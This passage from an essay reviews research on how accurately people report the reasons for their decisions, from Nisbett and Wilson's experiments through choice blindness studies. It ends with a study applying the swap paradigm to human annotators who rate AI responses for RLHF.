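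People also named influences that had made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. Both versions moved readers equally, but 86% of those who had read about the crib said that it had increased the emotional impact. This is weaker evidence of error than it looks, because the crib may have moved them even if the scene would have been just as upsetting without it.

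Nisbett and Wilson's most important experiment compared people's accounts of their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her excellent grades, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, heard each detail described in a sentence and guessed what its effect would be.

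| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other three ratings, the readers were mostly wrong, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common theories. They proposed that an account should count as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

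### Were the tests fair?

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978). According to the summary on PhilArchive, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

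The correlations in the table compare group averages, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less by the same amount, and both said so. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match the true average exactly, even though each reader knew something the observer did not. Each correlation also covers only five details.

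*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) explains a different objection to the stockings experiment, made by Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before, and the pairs are identical, she will always choose the one on the far right. She decides by comparing quality, as she says, and position only sets the order of her comparisons. Newell and Shanks liken her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice nobody would attribute to the unconscious influence of the day of the week.

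The objection is right that position helped cause the choice without being the shopper's reason for it. A 2025 philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know*, makes the related argument that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which introspection could reveal. But a shopper who thinks the last pair is better made is still mistaken, and swapping the pairs would have changed her choice. A benefits office would want to know if its verdicts depended on the order of the files, even if its caseworkers compared them sincerely. The shoppers were also never asked whether they had compared the pairs one after another, so the experiment does not show whether they could have described their own rule.

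Because the stockings were identical, people also had no real difference to report, and any explanation that cited better quality had to be wrong. The study is therefore a poor test of how well people report their reasons when they have good ones. Nisbett and Wilson said that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

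Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. They also argued that agreement between participants and observers is poor evidence against introspection. Two people can reach the same answer about the weather in different ways, one by looking out of the window and the other by reading the forecast. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could.

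The debate then stalled. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that other researchers had cited the 1977 article 2,633 times by May 2006, but that no research programme was continuing its experiments. It quotes the psychologist Peter White, who had concluded in the 1980s that the original claim was untestable because nobody could say how far a given report relied on introspection. Wilson became more cautious. According to the encyclopedia entry *Introspection illusion*, he conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. In *Self-Knowledge* (2004), he and Dunn wrote only that people lack "full access" to their mental processes, which hardly anyone would dispute. The useful question is which parts of a decision people can report, and under what conditions.

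### A hundred choices between two homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this accuracy separately for each person. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Two studies used homes, and a third used real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Each study had about 240 participants after exclusions.

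The researchers then inferred from the 100 choices how each person had decided. The textbook method is to give each home a value,

value = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉,

and to choose the home with the higher one. Each *a* is how much of an attribute the home has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person puts on that attribute. Suppose Ana's weights are 0.75 for size and 0.20 for the kitchen, and nothing else matters to her. The first home scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.415. The second scores 0.3 and 0.9, so its value is 0.405, and she narrowly prefers the first.

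Many people take shortcuts. Ana could look only at size and choose the first home. She could give equal weight to everything she cares about and choose the second home, which would then score 1.2 to the first home's 0.7. She could also note only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring how much better it is. People can combine some of these shortcuts. The methods sometimes lead to different choices, so 100 choices give a fair indication of which method and weights a person used. The textbook method was the best fit for only 40% of participants.

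Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those in the fitted model was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to report their weights accurately. But the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without the people who had used only one attribute.

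People were much worse at describing their strategy. In the home studies, 35% and 36% reported the right combination of shortcuts, and with films 47% did, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A person could therefore know that size mattered most and still be wrong about how they used it, for example by remembering that they weighed several attributes against each other when they had chosen the larger home nearly every time.

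Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 comparison with outsiders, but gave the outsiders much more information. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and strategy accurately. Participants had no such bonus, but their reports of their own weights were still more accurate. The average correlation for homes was 0.80 for participants and about 0.63 for observers, and for films it was 0.57 and about 0.32. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the right strategy. Their reports therefore passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set, which was to be more accurate than outsiders' reports.

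The gap in accuracy between participants and observers may not come entirely from introspection. For example, a participant may know from past flat-hunting that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report more accurately, and observers who resembled their participant in age and background did no better than others. Even so, they do not claim to have ruled this out. A participant may also have made a rule at the start, such as always taking the larger home, and recalled it afterwards. She would then really know how she decided, without having inspected a hidden process.

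Specialists underestimated how well people know what matters to them. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. The scientists were almost exactly right about how poorly people know their own strategies, predicting 36% on average.

People who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others in explaining their decisions. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about self-reflection reliably predicted it. Managers therefore cannot use reviewers' own ratings of their self-knowledge to identify those who have it.

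This is compatible with the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about different influences. Their participants reported on nine attributes listed in a table, all sensible reasons to choose a home. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people would not think of, such as position. A person could correctly report how much each of the nine attributes mattered to them and still slightly prefer whichever home was on the left. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effects of subtle visual cues, which would be closer to the older experiments.

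The choices were also matters of personal taste. Nobody can tell Ana that she is wrong to want a large home, so she has no reason to hide it. A caseworker, however, has to apply rules to another person's claim, and she could be swayed by things she would be embarrassed to admit. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that involve social bias.

### Do professionals know how they decide?

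For decades, researchers have used a similar method on experts. They give an expert many cases that vary in certain *cues*, which are features of the case or its presentation that may sway the verdict. They then fit a statistical model to the verdicts and compare each cue's weight in the model with the importance the expert says it has.

In an early study, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1972) asked 13 stockbrokers to assess shares using eight cues. Newell and Shanks report that the weights the brokers said they gave the cues had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their assessments. Each cue was the most important one according to at least one broker. Experts in such studies tended to overstate the role of minor cues and understate that of major ones.

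Some of the mismatch between people's explanations and models of their decisions may come from the method. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. Researchers usually invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, so that the model can separate their effects. The doctor may then rely on excess weight for one patient and blood pressure for the next. The model assigns moderate importance to each, while the doctor reasonably says that both are very important. Morris and colleagues add that older studies of everyday choices assumed that everyone weighs each factor and adds up the results, which makes people who use a shortcut seem unaware of how they decided.

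Experts do better when they only have to recognise their own way of deciding. Clare Harries and colleagues (2000) asked family doctors whether they would prescribe drugs, such as those that lower blood fats, to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of cue weights, which show how much each piece of patient information affected a doctor's decisions. One chart was their own and the other 11 were their colleagues'. Each doctor chose the three charts that seemed most like their own practice. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

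The result also bears on Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for experts' occasional accuracy. They thought that stockbrokers and clinicians merely recite what they were trained to look for. To test this, they suggested checking whether an expert's stated weights predict his decisions better than the weights he would attribute to a colleague do. Harries and colleagues' test is similar, because training that the doctors share would not help a doctor recognize which of 12 doctors' charts is hers. The doctors must have known something about their individual habits, although in half the cases it was not enough to find the chart.

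English magistrates appear to have known less about the reasons for their decisions, or to have admitted less. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, asked 81 of them whether to release imaginary defendants before trial, with or without conditions, or keep them in custody. The cases varied on nine cues, including the offence, the defendant's race, the strength of the evidence and the prosecution's request. The magistrates then ranked the cues by importance, and Dhami modelled each magistrate's decisions in 27 cases.

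A simple rule fitted magistrates' bail decisions better than two models that added up all the cues. The rule checks cues one at a time and predicts conditions or custody as soon as one cue supports it. For example, if the prosecution wants conditions, the rule predicts conditions or custody without using any other cue. If no cue it checks supports a stricter decision, it predicts unconditional release. Some magistrates relied on cues that bail law recognises and others on cues it does not, but Dhami found that magistrates did not report the unrecognised cues as influential.

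The magistrates were nonetheless confident, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10. Seven cases appeared twice, and the magistrates' consistency between the two decisions averaged 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Twenty-nine magistrates were perfectly consistent, while 12 scored below 0.40. Confidence was unrelated to consistency.

With nine cues, twenty-seven cases were too few for Dhami to fit a standard regression model, so the best-fitting rule may not describe how any given magistrate thought. It is also unclear why magistrates didn't mention improper cues. A magistrate who ranks the offence above the defendant's race may not know that race influenced her, or may know but not want to write it down. In either case, her ranking matches the legal criteria more closely than it matches how she decided.

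Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested models of bail decisions in two real courts and found that a simple rule again predicted the decisions best. The courts were following what the police, the prosecution or an earlier bench had decided, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A magistrate who follows them is like the caseworker who takes the AI's advice from the top of the screen.

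People can be accurate about why they decided without professional training. *Simply criminal* (2011), a study of burglars judging whether a house was occupied, reports that most of them correctly named the cue that mattered most in models of their decisions. Their answers to an open question matched the models better than their ratings of each cue did. Burglars have a practical interest in judging occupancy well, and no official list of considerations they are expected to cite.

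### What helps, and what AI review offers

People report their reasons most accurately when what influenced them was easy to notice, was a plausible reason for the decision, and had few plausible alternatives. Nisbett and Wilson argued this in 1977, and the high correlations for weights in the study of homes are consistent with it. A caseworker has some of these advantages. The contract and the missing request for another shift are in front of her, and she knows from the rules that they matter. If she actually weighs the file, she can probably say which of the two influenced her more.

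Written criteria do less to help a reviewer explain her decision accurately if she followed a hunch, because she can still cite them as her reasons. An AI's summary of the file may give her several more reasons to cite. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's accounts to be wrong when plausible reasons that had no influence are easy to find. Written criteria therefore make a rationale more likely to be accurate when reviewers follow them, but they also make inaccurate rationales harder to recognise.

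An annotator comparing two chatbot answers is more like the shopper choosing stockings. The two answers may be almost equally good, and one has to appear first. If order sways the choice, the annotator is unlikely to notice, because order does not seem like a reason to prefer an answer. The same is probably true of tiredness late in a shift. Reviewers can report how much they cared about accuracy or tone and still be unable to say whether order or tiredness affected them.

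The AI's recommendation is different because it is usually easy to see and is a plausible influence. A caseworker may know that she followed it but have nowhere to say so on a form that asks for grounds under the benefit rules. She also has a reason not to say so if her employer pays her to check the AI. Leaving it off the form is therefore not evidence that she was unaware of its influence, and an investigator would have to ask her privately before drawing that conclusion.

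The accuracy of people's accounts also depends on when and how they are asked. Nisbett and Wilson expected accounts to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what was in front of them and fill the gaps with common theories. Newell and Shanks describe experiments by David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) in which people learning to make predictions rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction. Their ratings agreed well with models of what they had done. Many reviewers likewise write a rationale within minutes of each verdict, which is better than asking them at the end of the month what they generally look for. Newell and Shanks also report that the accounts 12 of 19 flight instructors gave in structured interviews predicted their judgements better than fitted models did. A reviewer who has only a box for a sentence or two gets much less chance to explain how she decides.

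## Do people notice when they are asked to defend a choice they did not make?

When people explain choices they made, researchers have to estimate the true reasons with a statistical model, which may be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by asking people to explain a choice they had not made. If someone chose a blonde woman's photograph but says they chose it for the other woman's dark hair, that cannot be the true reason.

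Their result became known as *choice blindness*. Here the term means that a person asked to defend an option they didn't choose doesn't report the mismatch. Johansson and colleagues made the stronger claim that the person doesn't notice it. Noticing the mismatch without reporting it is called *covert detection*, and researchers disagree about how often it happens.

### The card trick

An experimenter held up two black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both cards face down and slid one across the table. In most trials, this card showed the chosen face. In a *swap trial*, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid over the hidden card with the rejected face and covered the card left behind with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card about two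 seconds after the faces had gone out of sight and had to say why they had chosen it.

Each participant judged 15 pairs and explained six choices, three of them after a swap. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had unlimited time. Participants objected at once in only 46 of 354 swap trials, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and saw clearly different faces objected at once to no more than 27% of swaps.

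The experimenters then interviewed everyone, asking first what they thought of the experiment and later whether anything about the pictures had seemed strange. They described a hypothetical experiment with swapped faces to those who had voiced no suspicion. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed the swaps in such an experiment. Finally, the experimenters revealed the trick and asked anyone who now claimed to have noticed to pick out the swapped faces. Counting all these claims, participants had caught at most 26% of the swaps.

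Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of swapped and real choices. Explanations of swaps were about as long as the others, and participants were no more likely to have nothing to say. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of cases.

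Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been reasons for the original choice. Other explanations described the face the participant had originally chosen. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman claimed to have chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations, such as that the woman had a nice face, could have applied to either picture.

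A year later Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler signs in a new set of recordings. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swaps that participants had accepted, counting hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and other features. When participants talked for up to a minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in shorter explanations or in the 2005 recordings. The team made nearly fifty comparisons, so a couple of differences that size could be due to chance.

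Johansson and colleagues suggested that explanations of real choices may also contain a lot of confabulation. The similarity between these explanations and those for choices people did not make does not prove this, because "She has nice eyes" can be the true reason for one choice and an invention for another. But the similarity does make the wording of an explanation a poor guide to whether it is true.

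### From faces to politics

In a commentary published with the 2006 article, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people hardly care which of two strangers is prettier. They also suspected that some participants had noticed the swaps but did not want to say so. They proposed testing moral decisions instead.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this with 160 people they met in a park. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime. When they turned the page, a slip of paper came away from the form and exposed reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should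 be permitted. The experimenter then asked them to read the statement aloud and explain their rating.

Participants caught 41% of the reversals immediately and just under half in all, but 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of their first view. People with stronger opinions caught more reversals, but they missed nearly a third even when their original answer was at an extreme of the scale (1 or 9).

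People may have caught more swaps than in the card trick because they cared more about the subject. Correcting a form is also easier than telling a researcher that he has handed over the wrong photograph. Ticking the wrong box is a common mistake, and those who objected to the reversals typically said that they must have misread the question.

People can miss most of the changes to their answers even when they care about the subject. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey, given before the 2010 Swedish election, on 12 issues that divided the two main coalitions. The experimenter secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik,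 Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in Argentina caught 40% of altered answers in a street survey and 45% online.

### Do people come to prefer what they defended?

After the explanations, the Swedish experimenters added up the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. When participants then restated how they meant to vote, their answers had moved an average of 15.9 points towards the altered total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among people with unaltered answers. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. Hall and colleagues measured this in the same session, so they could not tell how anyone eventually voted.

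The Argentine experiments did not find this effect. None of the 56 people in the street survey changed their voting intention, and some said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it. In the online version, completed by 3,106 people, 5% of those whose answers were altered changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) reported in *Depolarizing American voters* that American voters saw themselves as more open to rival candidates after false feedback on their answers, at least temporarily.

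In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues measured how long such a change lasts. In Singapore, 32 people chose between pairs of faces on a computer, with five swaps each, and later rated every face separately. They rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one when they had only made a choice, 0.91 above when they had also explained it, and 0.38 above when they had explained a swapped choice. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58.

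In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that people's political views were still closer to their altered answers a week later. The shift was larger among those who had also given arguments for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. This suggests that giving reasons for a view can strengthen it, even if the person did not hold it before.

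These shifts fit Cushman's account of rationalisation, in which people adopt beliefs that would make sense of what they have done. People seem to rely partly on their own actions to tell what they chose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement, and this too changed their later preferences. However, some of the shifts may have a simpler explanation. A person who looks again at a rejected face may decide they like it after all.

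### Why a false report can feel certain

In the card trick, experimenters know which face a participant pointed to, but not how clear the preference was. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, used brain recordings to estimate something similar. Their 30 participants saw a half-transparent face and spiral overlaid for five seconds, and chose which to concentrate on. The two images repeatedly grew clearer and fainter, with one clearest when the other was faintest. Scalp electrodes picked up brain activity that tended to follow the image the person was attending to.

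A computer reconstructed a rhythm from this activity and calculated how well it correlated with the rise and fall of each image. It took the image with the higher correlation to be the person's choice. The strength of the evidence for that choice was the difference between the two correlations, ignoring the sign:

strength = |*c*(face) − *c*(spiral)|.

The screen then displayed the image the participant had supposedly chosen. In a quarter of the 480 trials, the researchers deliberately showed the other one. Participants often had to report which image they had concentrated on and how sure they were. The researchers had warned them that the feedback could be false. Participants were not asked for reasons, so the study measured false reports of a choice but not false rationales for it.

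Reports matched the brain recording 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. After true feedback, confident reports matched more often than unconfident ones (80% versus 58%). After false feedback, confident reports matched less often (46% versus 66%).

To explain this, Rebouillat and colleagues propose that people combine their memory of their choice with what the screen shows them, and rely more on whichever seems more reliable. Suppose Ana concentrates hard on the face, and the screen then shows the spiral. She may correctly report the face, but the conflict makes her less sure. If her attention had wandered, she would remember little that conflicted with the screen, so she would report the spiral and feel confident about it.

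The brain recordings fit this explanation. When the evidence in them was weaker and less steady, people gave more false reports and were surer of them.

The computer's mistakes are a problem for this result. In training trials, where the researchers told participants which image to watch, the computer identified the image correctly about 78% of the time. If it misread Ana's choice and then reversed the feedback, the screen would show her actual choice. She would agree, correctly and with confidence, and the researchers would count her report as a confabulation.

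Such mistakes cannot explain all the reports counted as false. If the computer had done equally well in the main experiment and false feedback had misled nobody, about 22% of reports would still have counted as false, but 43% did. The mistakes could still explain some of the confidence in supposedly false reports. Rebouillat and colleagues checked practice trials in which they knew the right answer, and found that the evidence was no weaker when the computer was wrong. This weakens the objection, although each person did only 20 of these trials.

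### People who notice and say nothing

Taya and colleagues found signs of the covert detection that Moore and Haggard had suspected. Of their 32 participants, 12 objected to a swap at the time, but another 12 mentioned swaps afterwards when asked in a questionnaire about problems with the task.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to measure covert detection. The 64 participants each made 30 choices between two pictures on a computer. One group chose between colour photographs and the other between black-and-white pictures of women's faces. Before participants had to explain a choice, the computer showed them the picture they had chosen or, in eight of the 30 cases, the one they had rejected. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end,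 the researchers told participants that some choices had been swapped, gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked them to mark the ones they thought had been swapped.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 | 110 |
| Swaps not reported | 138 | 68 |
| Unreported swaps identified later | 115 | 20 |

(The counts of reported and unreported swaps leave out 11 answers that were too vague to classify.)

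Participants later identified 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they had not reported, and Grassi and colleagues estimate that they had noticed all 135 at the time. Participants identified 83% of the unreported swaps of photographs but only 29% of those of faces. The combined figure is closer to the rate for photographs because more people took part in that experiment. The experiment with faces is the better comparison for the 2005 card trick.

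The figure for faces may be too low, because people forget unfamiliar faces easily. Participants later identified only 53% of the face swaps they had reported aloud, and they wrongly marked about 9% of the face pairs that the computer had not swapped. Suppose they remembered swaps they had silently noticed as well as those they had reported, and marked unnoticed swaps at the 9% error rate. If *n* is the share of unreported swaps they had noticed, then

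0.29 = 0.53*n* + 0.09(1 − *n*),

which makes *n* a little under a half. This is only a rough estimate. People probably remember a swap better if they complained about it, in which case the true share would be higher.

The memory test can also overstate how many people noticed the swaps, as Grassi and colleagues acknowledge. A participant who sees a pair again, prefers the picture on the left and remembers explaining the one on the right can work out that there must have been a swap, even without having noticed it at the time. The evidence for the photographs is better, because 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers revealed anything. With faces, 11 of the 20 who answered did so. After the researchers explained the swaps, everyone who answered claimed to have noticed them, but some of that may be hindsight.

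Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after real choices, whether or not they reported the swap. With faces, this happened even for swaps they neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues interpret the widening as surprise at a change the person had noticed. An earlier team, led by Philip Pärnamets, found the same widening but attributed it to mental effort without awareness. We can't tell which interpretation is right from pupil size alone, because it doesn't show whether the person was conscious of the mismatch.

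The Argentine online survey leaves the same question open. People were less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they did not correct the altered ones. Rieznik and colleagues called this unconscious detection, but it could also be conscious doubt that people kept to themselves. The survey also placed every altered answer close to the middle of the scale, and people may be less confident in moderate opinions.

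Grassi and colleagues also asked participants why they had not reported swaps. In the photograph experiment, ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants who reported only some swaps mostly thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Others had found the two pictures about equally good, and one described the choice as "50:50". Promising people a better chance in a prize draw did not make them report more swaps.

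Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and exclaimed that they had not chosen that picture. They then gave reasons for choosing it anyway, because they assumed the experiment required them to.

People in the card trick probably had different reasons for silence. Nobody expects a photograph to change on a table, so a participant who remembers the other face may conclude that their memory is wrong. Speaking up would also mean accusing the experimenter of switching the photographs. Hall and Johansson's team replied to Moore and Haggard that many participants were astonished to learn of the swaps, which is hard to explain if they had noticed. The team was probably right about many of those participants. But nobody gave them a memory test with every pair in view, and the 2025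 results for faces suggest that a substantial minority could have noticed without saying so.

### Reasons for a rejected option

A participant who missed the swap and cited the wrong woman's dark hair was confabulating, but one who noticed and played along was not, because they knew they were not giving their real reason. Both fluently justified an option they had rejected, and did so within seconds. A listener who had not seen the original choice would have no good way to tell either of them from someone explaining a choice they had actually made.

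The results do not show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually false. Someone who chose a face for its smile can say so, and some participants gave their original reason even while holding the wrong picture. But a supervisor cannot treat a detailed, confident rationale as proof that the reviewer reached the recorded verdict for those reasons, or even that the reviewer reached that verdict at all.

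Suppose a caseworker decides to grant a claim, but a software fault records a denial and the form asks her to justify the denial. She may not notice the error, or she may notice it and assume that she clicked the wrong button or that a rule she doesn't know about changed the outcome. In any of these cases, she could write that the contract allowed the employer to change shifts, just as she would have if she had denied the claim for that reason.

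## Do people who rate AI answers defend choices they did not make?

In *preference annotation*, a person reads a prompt and two AI responses and picks the better response. Chatbot developers collect many thousands of these choices, or labels, and use them to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses. If it gives responses A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), its predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

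P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))),

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point for A means 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that responses people chose score higher than those they rejected. The developer then trains the chatbot to give responses that score highly. The whole process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

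### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the card trick with photographs to the rating of AI answers. Fifty people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, each chose the better response in 20 pairs. The pairs were drawn at random from 300 pairs of short responses in a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. After each of ten of these choices, a new page showed a single response, told the participant that they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four of the ten pages instead showed the response they had rejected. The pages didn't identify the response as A or B or show the pair side by side.

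Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass, a share close to the 87% in the original face study. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. Justifications after unreported swaps were again about as long as those for real choices and took about as much time to write.

Wu also sorted the justifications by the response they drew on.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
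|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the rejected response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

In Wu's main example of a justification that matches the rejected response, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that Venus shines like a star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page displayed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, but didn't explain where the name came from. The participant still praised it as specific and accurate, citing the brightness comparison, which appeared only in the response they had rejected.

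That point cannot have been the reason for the original choice. But the participant wrote about the response on the page, not their own thinking, so they may have been giving a sincere opinion of that response.

Such cases make up only about a fifth of the swaps. Participants more often described the response they had actually chosen. One wrote that the response went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of their choice but not of the text on the page. Wu suggests that these people remembered their choice and didn't realise that the page had changed. They may also have worked out what to write while choosing, then typed it without reading the page closely. In either case, many of them could have been giving their real reason for their real choice rather than confabulating. Vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", would fit almost any response,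 so they are not evidence for or against confabulation.

### How many people really missed the swap?

Participants counted as noticing the swap only if they wrote that the response was not the one they had selected. Someone who called the response on the page poor, without adding that they had picked the other one, counted as having missed the swap. Two language models did this coding and agreed on every case, which is plausible for such a simple task. Deciding which response a justification draws on is harder. Language models also did the first sorting for that question, followed by a manual check. Three more models then reviewed the justifications that seemed to match the rejected response, and their votes moved 13 to other categories. The figure of 42 is therefore less certain than the figure of 18.

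Eleven of the 50 participants objected to a swap at least once during the task, and nine others described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. If these 20 people had noticed every swap they encountered, participants would have noticed 40% of swaps, not 9%. That figure is probably too high, since a person could describe the swap after noticing it only once, or after realising later that something had been odd. But others may have noticed a swap and never mentioned it.

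People who noticed the wrong response had reasons not to mention it. It appeared on four of every ten justification pages, often enough for someone to conclude that it was part of the task, as the silent participants did in the picture experiments by Grassi and colleagues. Wu also admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95% for past jobs. Workers who depend on that rating may prefer to write a sentence of justification rather than report a problem.

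Many of the choices were probably between responses that participants found about equally good. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The labels are imperfect, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, but such low agreement suggests that people often saw little difference in quality between the responses. Some pairs may also have been nearly identical, because Wu excluded only those whose wording differed by a tenth or less. Missing a swap between two similar, equally good responses is a much smaller lapse than missing that a form now records the opposite of one's political views.

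Wu reports a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, which matches what a standard formula gives for 200 independent trials. The trials were not independent, because each person contributed four and all 18 objections came from 11 people. Allowing for this would make the interval roughly a quarter to a half wider, but the conclusion that most swaps went unreported would still hold.

Page layout matters more. Annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen throughout, as Wu acknowledges, and usually collect a choice without a written justification. An annotator who could see both responses, with her choice marked, would be much more likely to spot a swap. The result applies best when people explain a recorded choice after they can no longer see the alternative.

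### From unreported swaps to wrong labels

People didn't report 91% of the swaps in the experiment, but this is not an estimate of how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Platforms normally store the choice the annotator made, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Wu argues that covert detection makes no practical difference to RLHF, because an annotator who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same bad label as one who misses it. That would be right if the platform had stored the wrong choice.

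Software bugs can still make labels wrong. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings produced by an AI model. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. If a similar bug reversed human annotators' choices, the swap experiment suggests that asking them to justify the recorded choices would not reliably reveal it.

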